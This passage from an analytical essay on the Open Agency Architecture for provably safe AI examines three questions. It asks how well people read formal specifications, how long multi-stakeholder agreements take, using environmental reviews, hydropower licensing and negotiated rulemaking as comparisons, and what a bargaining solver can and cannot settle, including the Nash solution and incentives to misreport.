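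Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33 per cent, but because half of the formulas were valid, answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants leaned towards answering "valid". They were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of looking for a losing one. For a safety specification, wrongly accepting a clause is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the accepted clause goes into the deployed system, while a rejection leads to another meeting.

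The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A grid operator therefore couldn't use an expert's confidence to decide which clauses need a second look. Each case showed the raw formula, an English version with indented lines, or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

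In earlier studies, trained readers scored better but had some of the same problems. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, students on a course in formal specification recognised symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63 per cent of the time. Vinter and his co-workers found that computer scientists trained in the specification language Z often fell back on everyday reading habits, particularly when a formula referred to things in the real world. That is a bad sign for the OAA, whose clauses would all refer to real things such as hospitals. A reader who knows how hospitals work may assume that a clause about them makes sense.

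In a follow-up study, the same laboratory tried to improve the results with a better interface. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, recruited 55 people for a similar game with two possible answers, valid or invalid. A control group only judged the formulas. Two other groups had to draw routes for the robot before answering. They needed three winning routes that obeyed the formula to answer "valid", or one losing route to answer "invalid". The software told one of these groups whether each route obeyed the formula.

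| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups scored significantly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The differences between the groups were not significant, so drawing routes roughly doubled the time without a clear benefit. These averages exclude eight people who gave up. Participants had fewer answers to choose from than in the first study, so their overall accuracy of 65 per cent isn't an improvement on the earlier 45 per cent.

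Even the slower groups spent only about four minutes on each formula. At that pace, a tenants' association could read 100 clauses in under seven hours, so reading would add little delay. Ensuring that members read the clauses reliably would take much longer, because it would require training or extra rounds of review.

We can't infer the error rate for a real deployment from these experiments. Most participants were new to both the notation and the game, and they had a single session. Hospital managers would know their subject and could have weeks to ask questions. On the other hand, the participants' goal was unusually simple because everyone agreed on what winning meant. Stakeholders would have to compare a formula with wishes they are still working out, and the formulas would probably be longer. It would be unwise to plan on stakeholders doing much better without help.

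### Brevity, code review and AI assistants

Under his own 2022 post, davidad raised the objection that people struggle with even a few hundred lines of formal statements, though he hoped that short formulations, code review and AI assistants would help. His objection now looks too mild, because the formulas in the first study contained only 17 to 49 symbols each.

His hope for short formulations depends on natural abstractions, the idea that the world divides into categories that people and machines would both discover. If so, a formula built from those categories could be compact. He cited work by Critch and Garrabrant on a formal account of boundaries, such as the one between a living thing and its surroundings. A good definition of a boundary might capture in very few symbols what is wrong with cutting off a hospital. But it wouldn't determine whether 30 minutes is too long, which depends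 on the patients and the generators.

Brevity also seems to help readers less than one would expect. The complexity of a formula made no significant difference to accuracy in either study, although Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors on complex ones. The hospital formula is a single line and still has a loophole. A short specification takes less time to check because it has fewer clauses, but any of them can still mislead a reader.

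He also compared formal properties to laws, which have defined harmful behaviour more and more precisely and, in his view, greatly reduced it. Laws work even though few citizens read them, but judges can interpret a badly drafted law in light of its purpose. A controller applies a formula as written, even if it is badly drafted.

Code review is a better argument, because several readers can catch what one misses. But Google's three reviewers per line, davidad's example, have an easier task than stakeholders would. They read a language they use every day, and they can run the program and fix it after release if they overlooked something. Stakeholders would be reading unfamiliar notation. A good simulator might let them test a clause, but once the controller is running, a harmful clause may do its damage before anyone can fix it.

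Extra reviewers also create needless discussion, on top of the time they spend reading. Suppose that each of three reviewers is wrong 35 per cent of the time, as in the second study, that this rate is the same for sound and flawed clauses, and that their mistakes are independent. All three would then miss a flaw only about 4 per cent of the time (0.35³), but at least one would object to a sound clause about 73 per cent of the time (1 − 0.65³). In a specification with 90 sound clauses and 10 flawed ones, fewer than one flaw would be missed on average, while about 65 sound clauses would lead to needless discussion. If each discussion took an hour with six representatives, that would take up about 390 hours of their time.

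The reviewers' mistakes probably aren't independent either. If all three are inclined to accept a formula once they have thought of one case where it works, they will tend to miss the same loopholes, so a third reviewer with the same training may add little. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for such loopholes professionally, but nobody seems to have compared them with other readers on this task.

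The evidence on AI assistants is mixed and comes from small studies of students. Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?*, had 16 undergraduates turn English requirements into formal specifications, first without ChatGPT and then with it on a similar task. The specifications were no more correct with ChatGPT, even though the students had more practice by then. Students who trusted ChatGPT less tended to do better. The students took part in 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

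A newer tool did better in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), where seven master's students completed six tasks each, half by hand and half with AI help. The tasks were to add missing specifications to programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The tool substantially improved the students' success rate and speed. But each program came with tests that would pass only if the specification was correct, so the students and the tool could detect their mistakes. Nobody can supply such a test for what a tenants' association wants, because the association's own judgement is the only standard.

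AI may be more useful for finding faults than for writing formulas. In experiments with summaries, evaluators who saw AI-written critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than they did unaided. In davidad's plan, the elicitors that search for bad scenarios would help in a similar way, and in his 2024 thesis he calls for an interface that shows stakeholders sample trajectories (possible courses of events) alongside the proven guarantees. A hospital manager who would never spot the loophole in the formula above could say at once whether it is acceptable for the wards to be dark for 29 minutes in every 30.

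Both teams that ran the reading experiments recommend something like this. Siu and colleagues propose showing example plans next to a specification, and Hurley and colleagues propose software that finds edge cases for people to examine. One of their participants had already done a version of this by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is a much better way to check a safety rule than looking for a plan that works.

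Neither team has tested such a tool, which would have to choose its examples well. In the second study, people who wrongly accepted a flawed formula were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but probably assumed from a few good outcomes that there were no bad ones. An AI elicitor that shows stakeholders ten harmless evenings on the grid could mislead them in the same way.

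## How long do decisions shared among many affected parties take?

A stakeholder can check a formal clause alone, but a group has to agree on it. In the grid example, the operator, hospitals, factories and households would have to settle how likely a long blackout is allowed to be and who loses power first. Nobody has timed such a negotiation for a verified AI system. The nearest analogies are government decisions about dams, roads and pollution limits, which involve similar conflicts and leave dated records.

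The totals can mislead, though, because they combine different kinds of delay. A dam's licence might take seven years because the parties are arguing, because biologists need two seasons to count fish, or because a state office hasn't replied to a letter. An OAA deployment would certainly involve arguments, and it would require work on the world-model instead of fish counts. It might also have to wait for permits, but a conventional system would often need the same ones, so using OAA often wouldn't add that delay.

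### Environmental impact statements

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, such as approving a pipeline, before making them. The most thorough kind of study is an environmental impact statement. The agency publishes a notice of intent, asks the public what to examine, issues a draft, takes comments and publishes a final statement before it decides.

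The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act, has the best data. Its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements.

| Year of final statement | Median time from notice | Finished within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
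| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

Completion times varied widely. Over the full 15 years, agencies finished 28 per cent of the statements within two years, while 15 statements took between 13 and 14 years. From 2021 to 2024, the median time from notice to decision was 2.5 years, but a few slow cases raised the mean to 3.8 years.

Federal rules long gave the public at least 45 days to comment on a draft, which is about 6 per cent of the 2.2-year median. Agencies spend much of the remaining time on studies, drafting and consulting one another. Work on the statement sometimes stops altogether, but the Council on Environmental Quality couldn't subtract these pauses because agencies hadn't tracked them consistently. After the final statement, the rules required agencies to wait only 30 days before making a decision, but the median gap was 2.8 months.

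An agency must consider the comments but doesn't need anyone's consent, so these timings include very little bargaining. They are better evidence of how long it takes to study a project and consult people on it than of how long people take to agree.

About 99 per cent of federal environmental reviews take a shorter form than the full process, including exemptions for whole classes of project. At the Department of Transportation, environmental assessments, which fall between an exemption and a full review, took 9.6 months on average. That average covers only assessments that began and ended between 2021 and 2023, so it leaves out any that took longer than that period.

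In 2023, Congress set a two-year deadline for impact statements, though agencies can extend it. It is hard to tell how much the deadline has helped. The median completion time fell in 2024, but agencies had started many of those statements before the deadline existed, and the share finished within two years was no higher than in 2022. Under the Council on Environmental Quality's (2024) rules, the two years can also start before the notice of intent, for instance when an agency tells an applicant that its right-of-way request is complete. The statistics count from the notice of intent, so a review recorded as taking two years may have missed the legal deadline.

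The law has since changed again. In April 2025, the White House office withdrew its binding regulations and replaced them with guidance. In July, Congress allowed developers to pay 125 per cent of the expected cost of a review in return for an impact statement within a year. Congress seems to have assumed that a shortage of staff causes much of the delay, since a fee can pay for analysts but can't speed up wildlife surveys that have to wait for a breeding season.

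Early results will probably make reviews look faster than they are, because an environmental impact statement that began in late 2025 and is already finished must have been quick. Anyone can follow newer statements in Hochman's *NEPA EIS Dashboard* as agencies file them, but a fair test has to include reviews still under way.

### Hydropower licences

Hydropower licences in the United States are a closer match for the OAA, because each sets rules for running a machine that affects many people. A licence may fix the minimum flow below a dam, how fish get past it and when the owner releases water for canoeists. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issues each licence for a term of 30 to 50 years. Negotiations over a licence can involve the owner, up to 11 federal agencies, state officials, Native American tribes and environmental groups.

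Levine, Pracheil and colleagues (2021), in *An Examination of the Hydropower Licensing and Federal Authorization Process*, studied a random sample of 107 licences that the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had issued since October 2005. The time from the owner's first formal notice to the licence averaged 6.6 years, with a standard deviation of 3.4 years and a range of 1.1 to 19.5 years.

| Stage | Average length |
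| --- | --- |
| From notice to application, including talks about which studies to do, and the studies | 2.7 years |
| From application until FERC is ready to analyse it | 0.9 years |
| Environmental analysis | 1.2 years |
| From the end of the analysis to the licence | 1.7 years (calculated from the other figures) |

By the last stage, the studies and analysis are finished, and owners are often waiting for other authorities. For example, a state has to certify that the dam will meet the state's water-quality standards. This took 2.2 years on average from the first request, partly overlapping with the earlier stages. At the small Waterbury dam in Vermont, the certificate took 15.3 of the 19.5 years and came with 11 conditions. Those conditions seem unlikely to have needed 15 years of discussion, but FERC's files generally don't explain why certificates are late.

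Some of the other delays came from incomplete applications, which added an average of 123 days to endangered species consultations with the US Fish and Wildlife Service and 316 days to those with the federal fisheries agency. An OAA process could avoid some of this delay if its software blocked each review until the paperwork was complete.

Renewing a hydropower licence took 7.6 years on average, compared with 5.0 for a first licence. Levine and colleagues think this is because developers choose easy sites for new projects, such as an existing dam that has no turbines yet. An AI grid controller would be more like a renewal, since it would take over a system whose users already have grievances. Long talks need not interrupt service, though, because human dispatchers could keep running the grid, just as an old dam can keep generating while its renewal is negotiated.

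### What a settlement adds

Some parties negotiate a package of licence conditions among themselves and submit it to FERC as a settlement agreement. This is the closest match in the hydropower data to stakeholders agreeing on a specification. Licences with a settlement took 8.4 years on average, compared with 5.6 years for those without one.

Part of that gap exists because settlements are much more common in renewals, which take longer anyway. Renewals alone averaged 8.3 years with a settlement and 6.4 years without one. Even this 1.9-year gap probably overstates the delay that negotiation causes, because parties tend to settle where the dam is large and the problems are complicated. Levine and colleagues point out that the same disputes might have taken even longer without a settlement.

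The owners of 82 projects reported the cost of their applications. Without four outliers, the median was $960,000 in 2019 dollars, and the middle half ranged from $373,000 to $2.6 million. The three most expensive applications cost between $22 million and $56 million.

| | With a settlement | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of projects | 22 | 56 |
| Median cost of the application | $3.9 million | $756,000 |
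| Median capacity | 35 MW | 5.1 MW |
| Median cost per kilowatt | $106 | $120 |

Settlements were five times as expensive overall, but they involved larger projects. Per kilowatt, the median cost was slightly lower with a settlement than without one, so the data show no sign that negotiating a package is expensive in itself. However, the owners counted different costs. One reported $50,000 and left out some of its legal fees, while another reported more than $40 million for ten years of planning, consultation and studies. The figures also exclude spending by agencies, tribes and environmental groups.

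Small projects cost far more to license relative to their capacity. Most of those below about 1 MW cost over $200 per kilowatt, while the median for those above 100 MW was $15. Much of the work is the same for a dam of any size, and the same would probably be true for a controller. A stakeholder process that a national grid could easily afford might therefore be too expensive for a single hospital.

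FERC's default procedure since 2005 follows a schedule. Once owners had applied, it took 2.6 years on average, compared with 4.2 under the traditional procedure. The whole process averaged 6.0 years compared with 6.8, but this difference was not statistically significant. The clearer benefit was predictability, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years instead of 3.8. A grid operator that has to book engineers and finance in advance might value predictability more than a slightly shorter average.

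People on all sides said they argued most about the studies, including which effects to examine and whether existing data were good enough. Licences also took longer when more studies were disputed. In an OAA deployment, the parties would have these arguments about the world-model instead. A power company may want the model to treat its plants as very reliable, while a hospital that has been through a blackout may not, and no proof can settle that disagreement.

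The interviews also revealed problems that better modelling wouldn't solve. Agencies changed staff halfway through a case, local environmental groups couldn't spare anyone for years of meetings, and each side suspected the others didn't intend to compromise. Even agreeing on how to reform the process was slow, though it required no fish counts or water certificates. According to the Business Council for Sustainable Energy's *The Importance of Hydropower Licensing Reform*, a coalition negotiated for over two years before it had a bill, which reached the Senate in May 2023.

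### Negotiated regulations

In negotiated rulemaking, a US agency invites representatives of companies, trade associations and citizens' groups to draft a regulation with it. They aim for consensus, which means unanimity unless they all agree to a lower threshold. The agency then normally proposes the draft and takes public comments as usual. Supporters expected this to save time and prevent lawsuits, because opponents would settle their differences at the start.

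Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, timed all 35 regulations that federal agencies had negotiated with affected parties and completed by the end of 1996. The median was 651 days, or about 1.8 years, and the mean was 835 days. The fastest, on operating drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days. The slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took 2,528 days, or nearly seven years, and one party left the talks before the end.

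Kerwin and Furlong studied 150 substantial ordinary regulations at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which took 1,108 days on average. Four negotiated EPA regulations from the same period averaged 778 days, 11 months less. Supporters of negotiation often cited this result, but the medians of the two groups were almost identical (868 and 872 days).

Coglianese added the EPA's other negotiated regulations, which brought the total to 12 and raised the average to 1,013 days. That is still about three months shorter than Kerwin and Furlong's 1,108 days, but he counted from the public announcement of the talks, while they used internal files and so included preparation. For the four regulations in both studies, the difference was 131 days. If the other eight needed as much preparation, the average for all 12 would be 1,144 days, which is longer than 1,108.

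Negotiation also takes more effort. EPA managers who took part in talks spent far more time on them than on an ordinary regulation, and their staff still had to draft the legal text and answer public comments afterwards. A tenants' association may find several intense months harder than two slow years, even if the total hours are the same.

A dispute over a coal-fired power station near the Grand Canyon gives an idea of how long the bargaining itself takes. In 1991, the EPA proposed that the station cut its sulphur emissions by 70 per cent, measured over 30 days, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted 90 per cent, measured over three hours. After two months of intense talks, the two sides agreed on 90 per cent, measured over a full year. Presumably the longer period let the station emit more on some days if it emitted less later.

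An OAA specification would need this kind of trade. The limit and the period over which it applies are both terms in the formula, and conceding on one can secure agreement on the other. But the two months came after the EPA had spent years evaluating the problem, so the parties already knew roughly what each option would cost.

### Lawsuits after a consensus

The Grand Canyon agreement still ended up in court. Five irrigation districts that bought electricity from the station but had not been part of the talks sued because they expected higher bills. The court upheld the regulation about a year and a half after the EPA issued it.

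A regulation on cleaner petrol fared worse. The negotiators had reached what one report called a "nearly litigation-proof agreement", but within ten days of publication the American Petroleum Institute and Texaco challenged a provision that would have made refiners' data public. A trade association for tanker lorries, which had not been represented at the talks, then objected that the regulation held its members liable for the fuel they carried. Venezuela and Brazil also got part of it struck down at the World Trade Organization.

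Opponents challenged roughly a quarter of the EPA's regulations in court, but six of the 12 that had been negotiated. Officials used to say that about 80 per cent of the agency's regulations were challenged and that negotiation had cut this to 20 per cent. Coglianese traced the 80 per cent figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it.

The twelve cases are decent evidence against the official claim that the rate of legal challenges fell to 20 per cent, but weak evidence that negotiation provokes lawsuits. If each regulation had a 20 per cent chance of a challenge, six or more of the twelve would face one only about 2 per cent of the time. With a 25 per cent chance, that would happen about 5 per cent of the time.

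Philip Harter, a lawyer whose 1982 article helped launch negotiated rulemaking, replied that the durations were wrong for several regulations and that the count of lawsuits mixed serious challenges with minor ones. He has a point about the lawsuits. In the petrol case, one company sued over the baseline figure the EPA had assigned it, and the EPA agreed to correct the figure. That is a much smaller failure than a court throwing out the whole agreement. His complaint about durations is less convincing. For example, he noted that a new law had interrupted work on one of the regulations, but new laws interrupt ordinary regulations too.

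Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, rejected the criticisms and stood by his conclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* also mentions doubts about whether the approach is faster or leads to fewer lawsuits. Between 1983 and 1996, agencies used negotiated rulemaking for only 35 of about 47,600 regulations. With so few cases, a modest time saving could go undetected, but a large one should have been visible.

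### Citizens' assemblies

Representatives are easy to find for a hospital or a power company, but not for several million households. In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lottery to resemble the population hear evidence and make recommendations. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) compiled 289 exercises of this general kind.

Full citizens' assemblies took the longest. On average, they had 90 members who met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks, or about 6 per cent of the days in that period. Between meetings, members return to their jobs and the organisers prepare the next session. Deliberative polls, which survey a larger group before and after a short period of discussion, averaged 226 people and 1.6 days.

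Published budgets for citizens' assemblies vary widely. Climate Assembly UK had 108 members, who met over six weekends in 2020, and a budget of £520,000, or about £4,800 per member. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had 150 members, who met over seven weekends, and a budget of about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member. The French assembly probably cost more partly because its members worked with lawyers to turn their proposals into legal text. If so, agreeing on the specifications the OAA requires may also be expensive, because they must be even more precise than a draft law.

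Turning the French climate convention's proposals into law took longer than the convention itself. President Macron announced the convention in April 2019, and its members voted on their proposals in June 2020. Parliament passed the resulting law more than a year later, after the government had weakened or dropped many of the proposals. Members met again in early 2021 and rated the government's response poorly.

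An assembly could help draw ARIA's societal risk curves. But it has no authority to bind a power company or a hospital, so the organised parties would still have to negotiate with each other.

### How much of the time would recur

| What takes the time | Evidence | In an OAA deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing representatives and an agenda | about four months, for four EPA regulations | would recur |
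| Talks | two months for the Grand Canyon, 47 weeks for an average citizens' assembly, over two years for the hydropower bill | would recur |
| Studies, and arguments about them | part of the 2.7 years before a dam's owner applies | would become work on the world-model |
| Approval by other authorities | 2.2 years on average for a dam's water certificate | would recur in regulated industries, but often for conventional systems too |
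| Lawsuits | about a year and a half for the Grand Canyon | possible, even after a unanimous vote |

For a regional grid controller, a first agreement would probably take between six months, as for the Chicago drawbridges, and nearly two years, as for a typical negotiated regulation. This range is a judgement and assumes that the parties accept the world-model. If they dispute it, agreement would probably take years longer, judging by the hydropower record. The range excludes the time for any formal approval by a regulator.

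A second round should be quicker, because the representatives would know one another and most of the clauses would already exist. We can't check this against the hydropower figures, because decades pass between one licence and the next, and the people and environmental laws change in that time.

### What the delay buys

A slow process might be worth the delay if it led to better decisions or fewer disputes later. In the largest comparison, *Democracy in Practice* (2002), Beierle and Cayford scored 239 case studies of public participation in American environmental decisions. In most of the cases they could judge, participants had improved the decision, for instance by contributing facts or suggesting better options. Intensive processes such as mediation did better than public hearings.

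But they also found that some of the agreement in intensive processes came from leaving out difficult people or avoiding difficult issues. The Grand Canyon talks seem to fit, since the irrigation districts that later sued weren't there. A small group that meets often can reach a consensus more easily than a large one, perhaps partly because fewer people can object.

A US National Research Council panel reviewed the wider literature in 2008 and concluded in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions when agencies do it well, but can do harm when they do it badly. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests mostly on case studies. Researchers tend to write about the interesting cases, often rely on participants to judge whether the process went well, and cannot observe how the same decision would have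 turned out without the public.

Langbein and Kerwin interviewed people who had worked on EPA regulations and reported in 2000 that those who had negotiated the rules learned more and were more satisfied with the result. In the hydropower study, settlements sometimes led to benefits that the law might not have required, such as better fish passage or the removal of a dam elsewhere on the river. Levine and colleagues didn't measure the size of these benefits, so it is unclear whether they justify the extra time.

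The evidence that participation prevents later conflict is weaker and, apart from the EPA's lawsuits, consists mainly of correlations. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, reported that agencies that take longer over environmental reviews tend to win more often in court, and that agencies with short reviews, such as the US Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face a lawsuit. But logging in national forests has well-organised opponents, who might sue however long the review took. An agency can also spend an extra year on its paperwork without talking to anyone, so a longer review doesn't necessarily mean more participation.

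An OAA deployment therefore shouldn't count avoided lawsuits as a saving. In the United States, an outsider can challenge a negotiated regulation even if the committee agreed on it unanimously, and judges must give such a regulation no special deference. A vote by a grid's stakeholders would have still less legal weight. Formal clauses might also make a challenge easier to bring. When a dispatcher decides during a storm which district to disconnect, residents may never learn the reason, but a published specification would let them see in advance that their district would be disconnected first.

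## What part of a negotiation can a bargaining solver replace?

The two sides in the Grand Canyon case settled by trading a stricter emissions limit for a longer averaging period. In the OAA, a bargaining solver would search for trades like this. Once it has a number for what each policy is worth to each stakeholder, it can compare thousands of compromises in the time a committee needs to discuss one. But people still have to supply the numbers, and they have reasons to argue about them and sometimes to lie.

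### The calculation

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. Suppose two policies suit a factory equally well, but one causes fewer outages at the hospital, and nobody else minds which is chosen. The policy with more outages isn't Pareto-optimal, and software can discard it without causing a dispute.

Many Pareto-optimal policies usually remain, each of them best for somebody. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among them. Let u be a party's utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to it, and let d be its utility at the disagreement point, meaning what it gets if the talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains:

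(uA − dA)(uB − dB)

Let A be the factory and B a residents' group, and suppose that the Pareto-optimal outcomes are those where uA + uB = 1. If both would get nothing without a deal, the product is uA(1 − uA), which is largest when each party gets 0.5. Now suppose the factory owns a back-up generator, so that it would still have 0.2 if the talks failed. The product becomes (uA − 0.2)(1 − uA), which is largest at uA = 0.6 and leaves the residents with 0.4. In general, on this frontier:

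uA = (1 + dA − dB) / 2

Each party keeps what it would have had without an agreement, and the two split the rest equally. The generator improves what the factory would have without an agreement, so it gains the factory an extra 0.1 even if it is never used.

The calculation takes a fraction of a second here because we assumed the frontier. On a real grid, software would have to train many candidate policies to find the frontier. Dalrymple's 2024 call for proposals listed reaching a bargaining solution "in a reasonable number of iterations" as an open problem. This search takes computing time, but it doesn't require stakeholders to attend more meetings. In the Grand Canyon case, an instant solver would have saved at most the two months of talks, and none of the study that came before them.

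### What people still have to agree on

The parties can propose different disagreement points. The factory might assume that today's dispatchers would carry on, while the residents might reply that the regulator is about to protect homes anyway, which would raise their d from 0 to 0.3. If the factory's d stays at 0.2, the formula gives the factory 0.45 instead of 0.6. The two sides would then be arguing about the regulator's intentions instead of the outages. The world-model could forecast what would happen without the controller, but both sides would have to accept the assumptions behind the forecast.

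Nash's formula also favours parties who can cope without a deal. A family with a patient on a ventilator at home has a very low d and therefore a weak position. The stakeholders could agree to use a fairer, hypothetical disagreement point, but a party can still walk away if its real alternative is better than the resulting compromise.

The list of stakeholders also affects the result. If the factory's main supplier always wants the same outcome as the factory and counts as a separate stakeholder, the factory's gain enters the product twice. With both disagreement points back at zero, the solver maximises uA²(1 − uA), and the factory gets 0.67 instead of 0.5. Adding the supplier therefore has the same effect as doubling the factory's weight.

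Kolly and Segerie describe the OAA as replacing outer alignment, the technical problem of giving an AI system the right goal, with a political bargain. They doubt that a formal solver would make the bargain easy to organise. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, can help. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to choose who takes part. Organisers could draw a representative sample of the people affected, hold an election for representatives, or let people delegate their vote to someone they trust. Small children would need somebody to speak for them. These methods don't require a solver, and the grid operator would have to pay for them with or without one.

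The weights are harder to settle. Most voting theory assumes anonymity, meaning that two voters could swap ballots without changing the result. Conitzer and colleagues consider giving up anonymity when some people have more experience than others, and a hospital could similarly argue for more weight because its patients' lives are at stake. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, expect the right weights to differ between decisions. They want people to set the weights democratically, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, so that developers can't override the public with technical arguments. That is a sensible safeguard, but someone would still have to choose the council's members.

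Gains and losses are a little easier to measure because the parties don't have to agree on whether an hour without power is worse for a hospital than for a factory. If the hospital multiplies all its utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger and the same policy still wins. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) takes a different approach that also relies only on each person's own ranking. It measures how much of the space of possible policies lies above or below a given policy in that ranking.

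However, the split under Nash's formula depends on each party's attitude to risk. Suppose a factory and local residents are dividing £1 million in compensation. The factory values every pound equally, while the residents are cautious and care most about getting something, so their utility is the square root of their share. The formula gives the factory two-thirds of the money and the residents one-third. If the residents had also valued every pound equally, they would have received half.

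Finally, the parties have to agree on the rule that combines their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and the same ballots produce a different winner under each of three rules. Option A wins under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes. Option B wins under ranked pairs, which is based on head-to-head majorities, and option C wins under the Borda count, which awards points by rank. All three rules are reasonable, so a party that can predict the ballots may argue for whichever rule helps it.

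Under some rules, adding a near-identical option can also change the winner. In another of their examples, 52 per cent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Somebody then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent. The OAA's software would train many similar policies, so it would need a rule that avoids this problem.

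### How many questions people have to answer

Before the solver can compare policies, it needs each stakeholder's opinion of them as input. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, studied how many yes/no questions it takes to find something that everyone accepts. Their software may propose a mix of policies, such as one plan for disconnecting customers on 60 per cent of days and another on the remaining 40 per cent. A mix can be acceptable to everyone even when no single policy is. In their example with three parties and three options, at least one party rejects each option, but all three accept a mix of 25, 60 and 15 per cent.

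The simplest method is to learn everyone's limits in full. Suppose 200 stakeholders are considering four policies. Each stakeholder answers one question about each policy. The software then runs up to three searches for the mix of policies at which that stakeholder's answer changes from no to yes. Each search needs about seven questions to reach the nearest percentage point, because every answer halves the remaining range. That makes about 25 questions per stakeholder and 5,000 in total. With ten policies, the total rises to about 14,600.

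Adaptive questioning can save most of this work. The software proposes one mix, and the stakeholders accept or refuse it in turn. When somebody refuses, the software collects all of that stakeholder's limits, adjusts the mix and checks it with the others again. If only three of the 200 refuse, this takes at most about 870 questions. But if all 200 refused one after another, the repeated checks could bring the total to around 25,000, five times as many as the simple method.

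Choo and colleagues also have a version that questions a random sample of stakeholders in depth and gives more weight to those who refuse. It helps when stakeholders vastly outnumber policies, so it suits households better than organised groups. They prove that any method that is always right must ask a number of questions at least proportional to the number of stakeholders, since anyone left out might have refused. But if an experienced mediator, or perhaps an AI system, can guess a mix that everyone would accept, confirming it takes only 200 answers.

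An adaptive method needs fewer questions but can take longer, because the software has to wait for each refusal before it can make the next proposal. To learn everyone's limits in full, it can question all 200 stakeholders at the same time. If representatives can answer on the spot, the adaptive method might finish in a day. If each answer needs approval from a board that meets monthly, three refusals could take most of a year or longer, because learning one stakeholder's limits also takes several rounds.

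Having more objectives also increases the work. If a policy affects six things, such as price, emissions and the length of outages, and each can take five levels, there are 15,625 combinations, which is far too many to ask about one by one. If a stakeholder values each objective independently and in proportion to its level, five trade-offs are enough to work out their weights for all six. One trade-off might be how much they would pay to avoid an hour without power. But that amount might be £5 in spring and £100 in a heatwave, so asking about only five trade-offs can miss the cases that a safety specification most needs to cover.

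### Why the parties may not tell the truth

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that private information can prevent an efficient bargain. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know what an item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. If it is uncertain which of them values it more, no procedure can guarantee a sale every time a sale would benefit both. This result assumes that either side can refuse to take part and that nobody outside contributes money.

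The grid operator might want to pay a factory to accept disconnection in a shortage. Suppose the factory's cost and the value to the operator are each equally likely to be any amount from zero to £1 million. A deal would make sense half the time. Even the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the operator's value exceeds the factory's cost by at least £250,000, which happens 28 per cent of the time. The two sides lose about 16 per cent of the possible gain. A faster solver can't recover this loss, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers every procedure. A regulator could compel the deal, subsidise it or audit the factory's accounts, but each takes time or money.

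Conitzer and colleagues give an example of misreporting with ratings out of ten. One person thinks an AI system's response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating would make the average 5, but a rating of 0 would lower it to 4. If the group used the median instead, the result would be 6 either way, so lying wouldn't help.

Bachmann and colleagues therefore suggest median-based rules for choosing numerical thresholds. For the hospital clause, each stakeholder could name the highest probability of a long outage they would accept, and the specification would use the middle number. This is quick and hard to manipulate, but it doesn't account for how much each party has at stake, so two hospitals would hardly affect the result among 20 business groups. It also works best for one number at a time. If stakeholders want to trade the limit against the averaging period,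 as the parties did in the Grand Canyon case, they may again gain by lying, because, as Conitzer and colleagues point out, voters can sometimes benefit from dishonesty under any reasonable voting rule.

Parties can gain by misreporting under Nash's formula. In the factory example, a factory with no generator could claim a disagreement point of 0.2 and raise its share from 0.5 to 0.6. If the residents make the same claim, each side gets 0.5 again. If both claim disagreement points of 0.6, the claims total 1.2 and the solver finds no agreement, even though any split would have been better for both than none. The cautious residents could also raise their share of the compensation from a third to a half by pretending not to be cautious.

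Formal proof doesn't detect misreported utilities, because the software checks the policy against the utilities people reported. Nobody can inspect how much a family minds a cold evening the way an engineer can inspect a generator.

Unanimity adds the problem of hold-outs. Suppose a controller would save £10 million a year and ten parties must all approve it. Any party could refuse to sign for less than £3 million a year. If four parties do that, their demands exceed the whole saving and there is no deal. A solver that receives only yes/no answers can't tell a bluff from a real limit.

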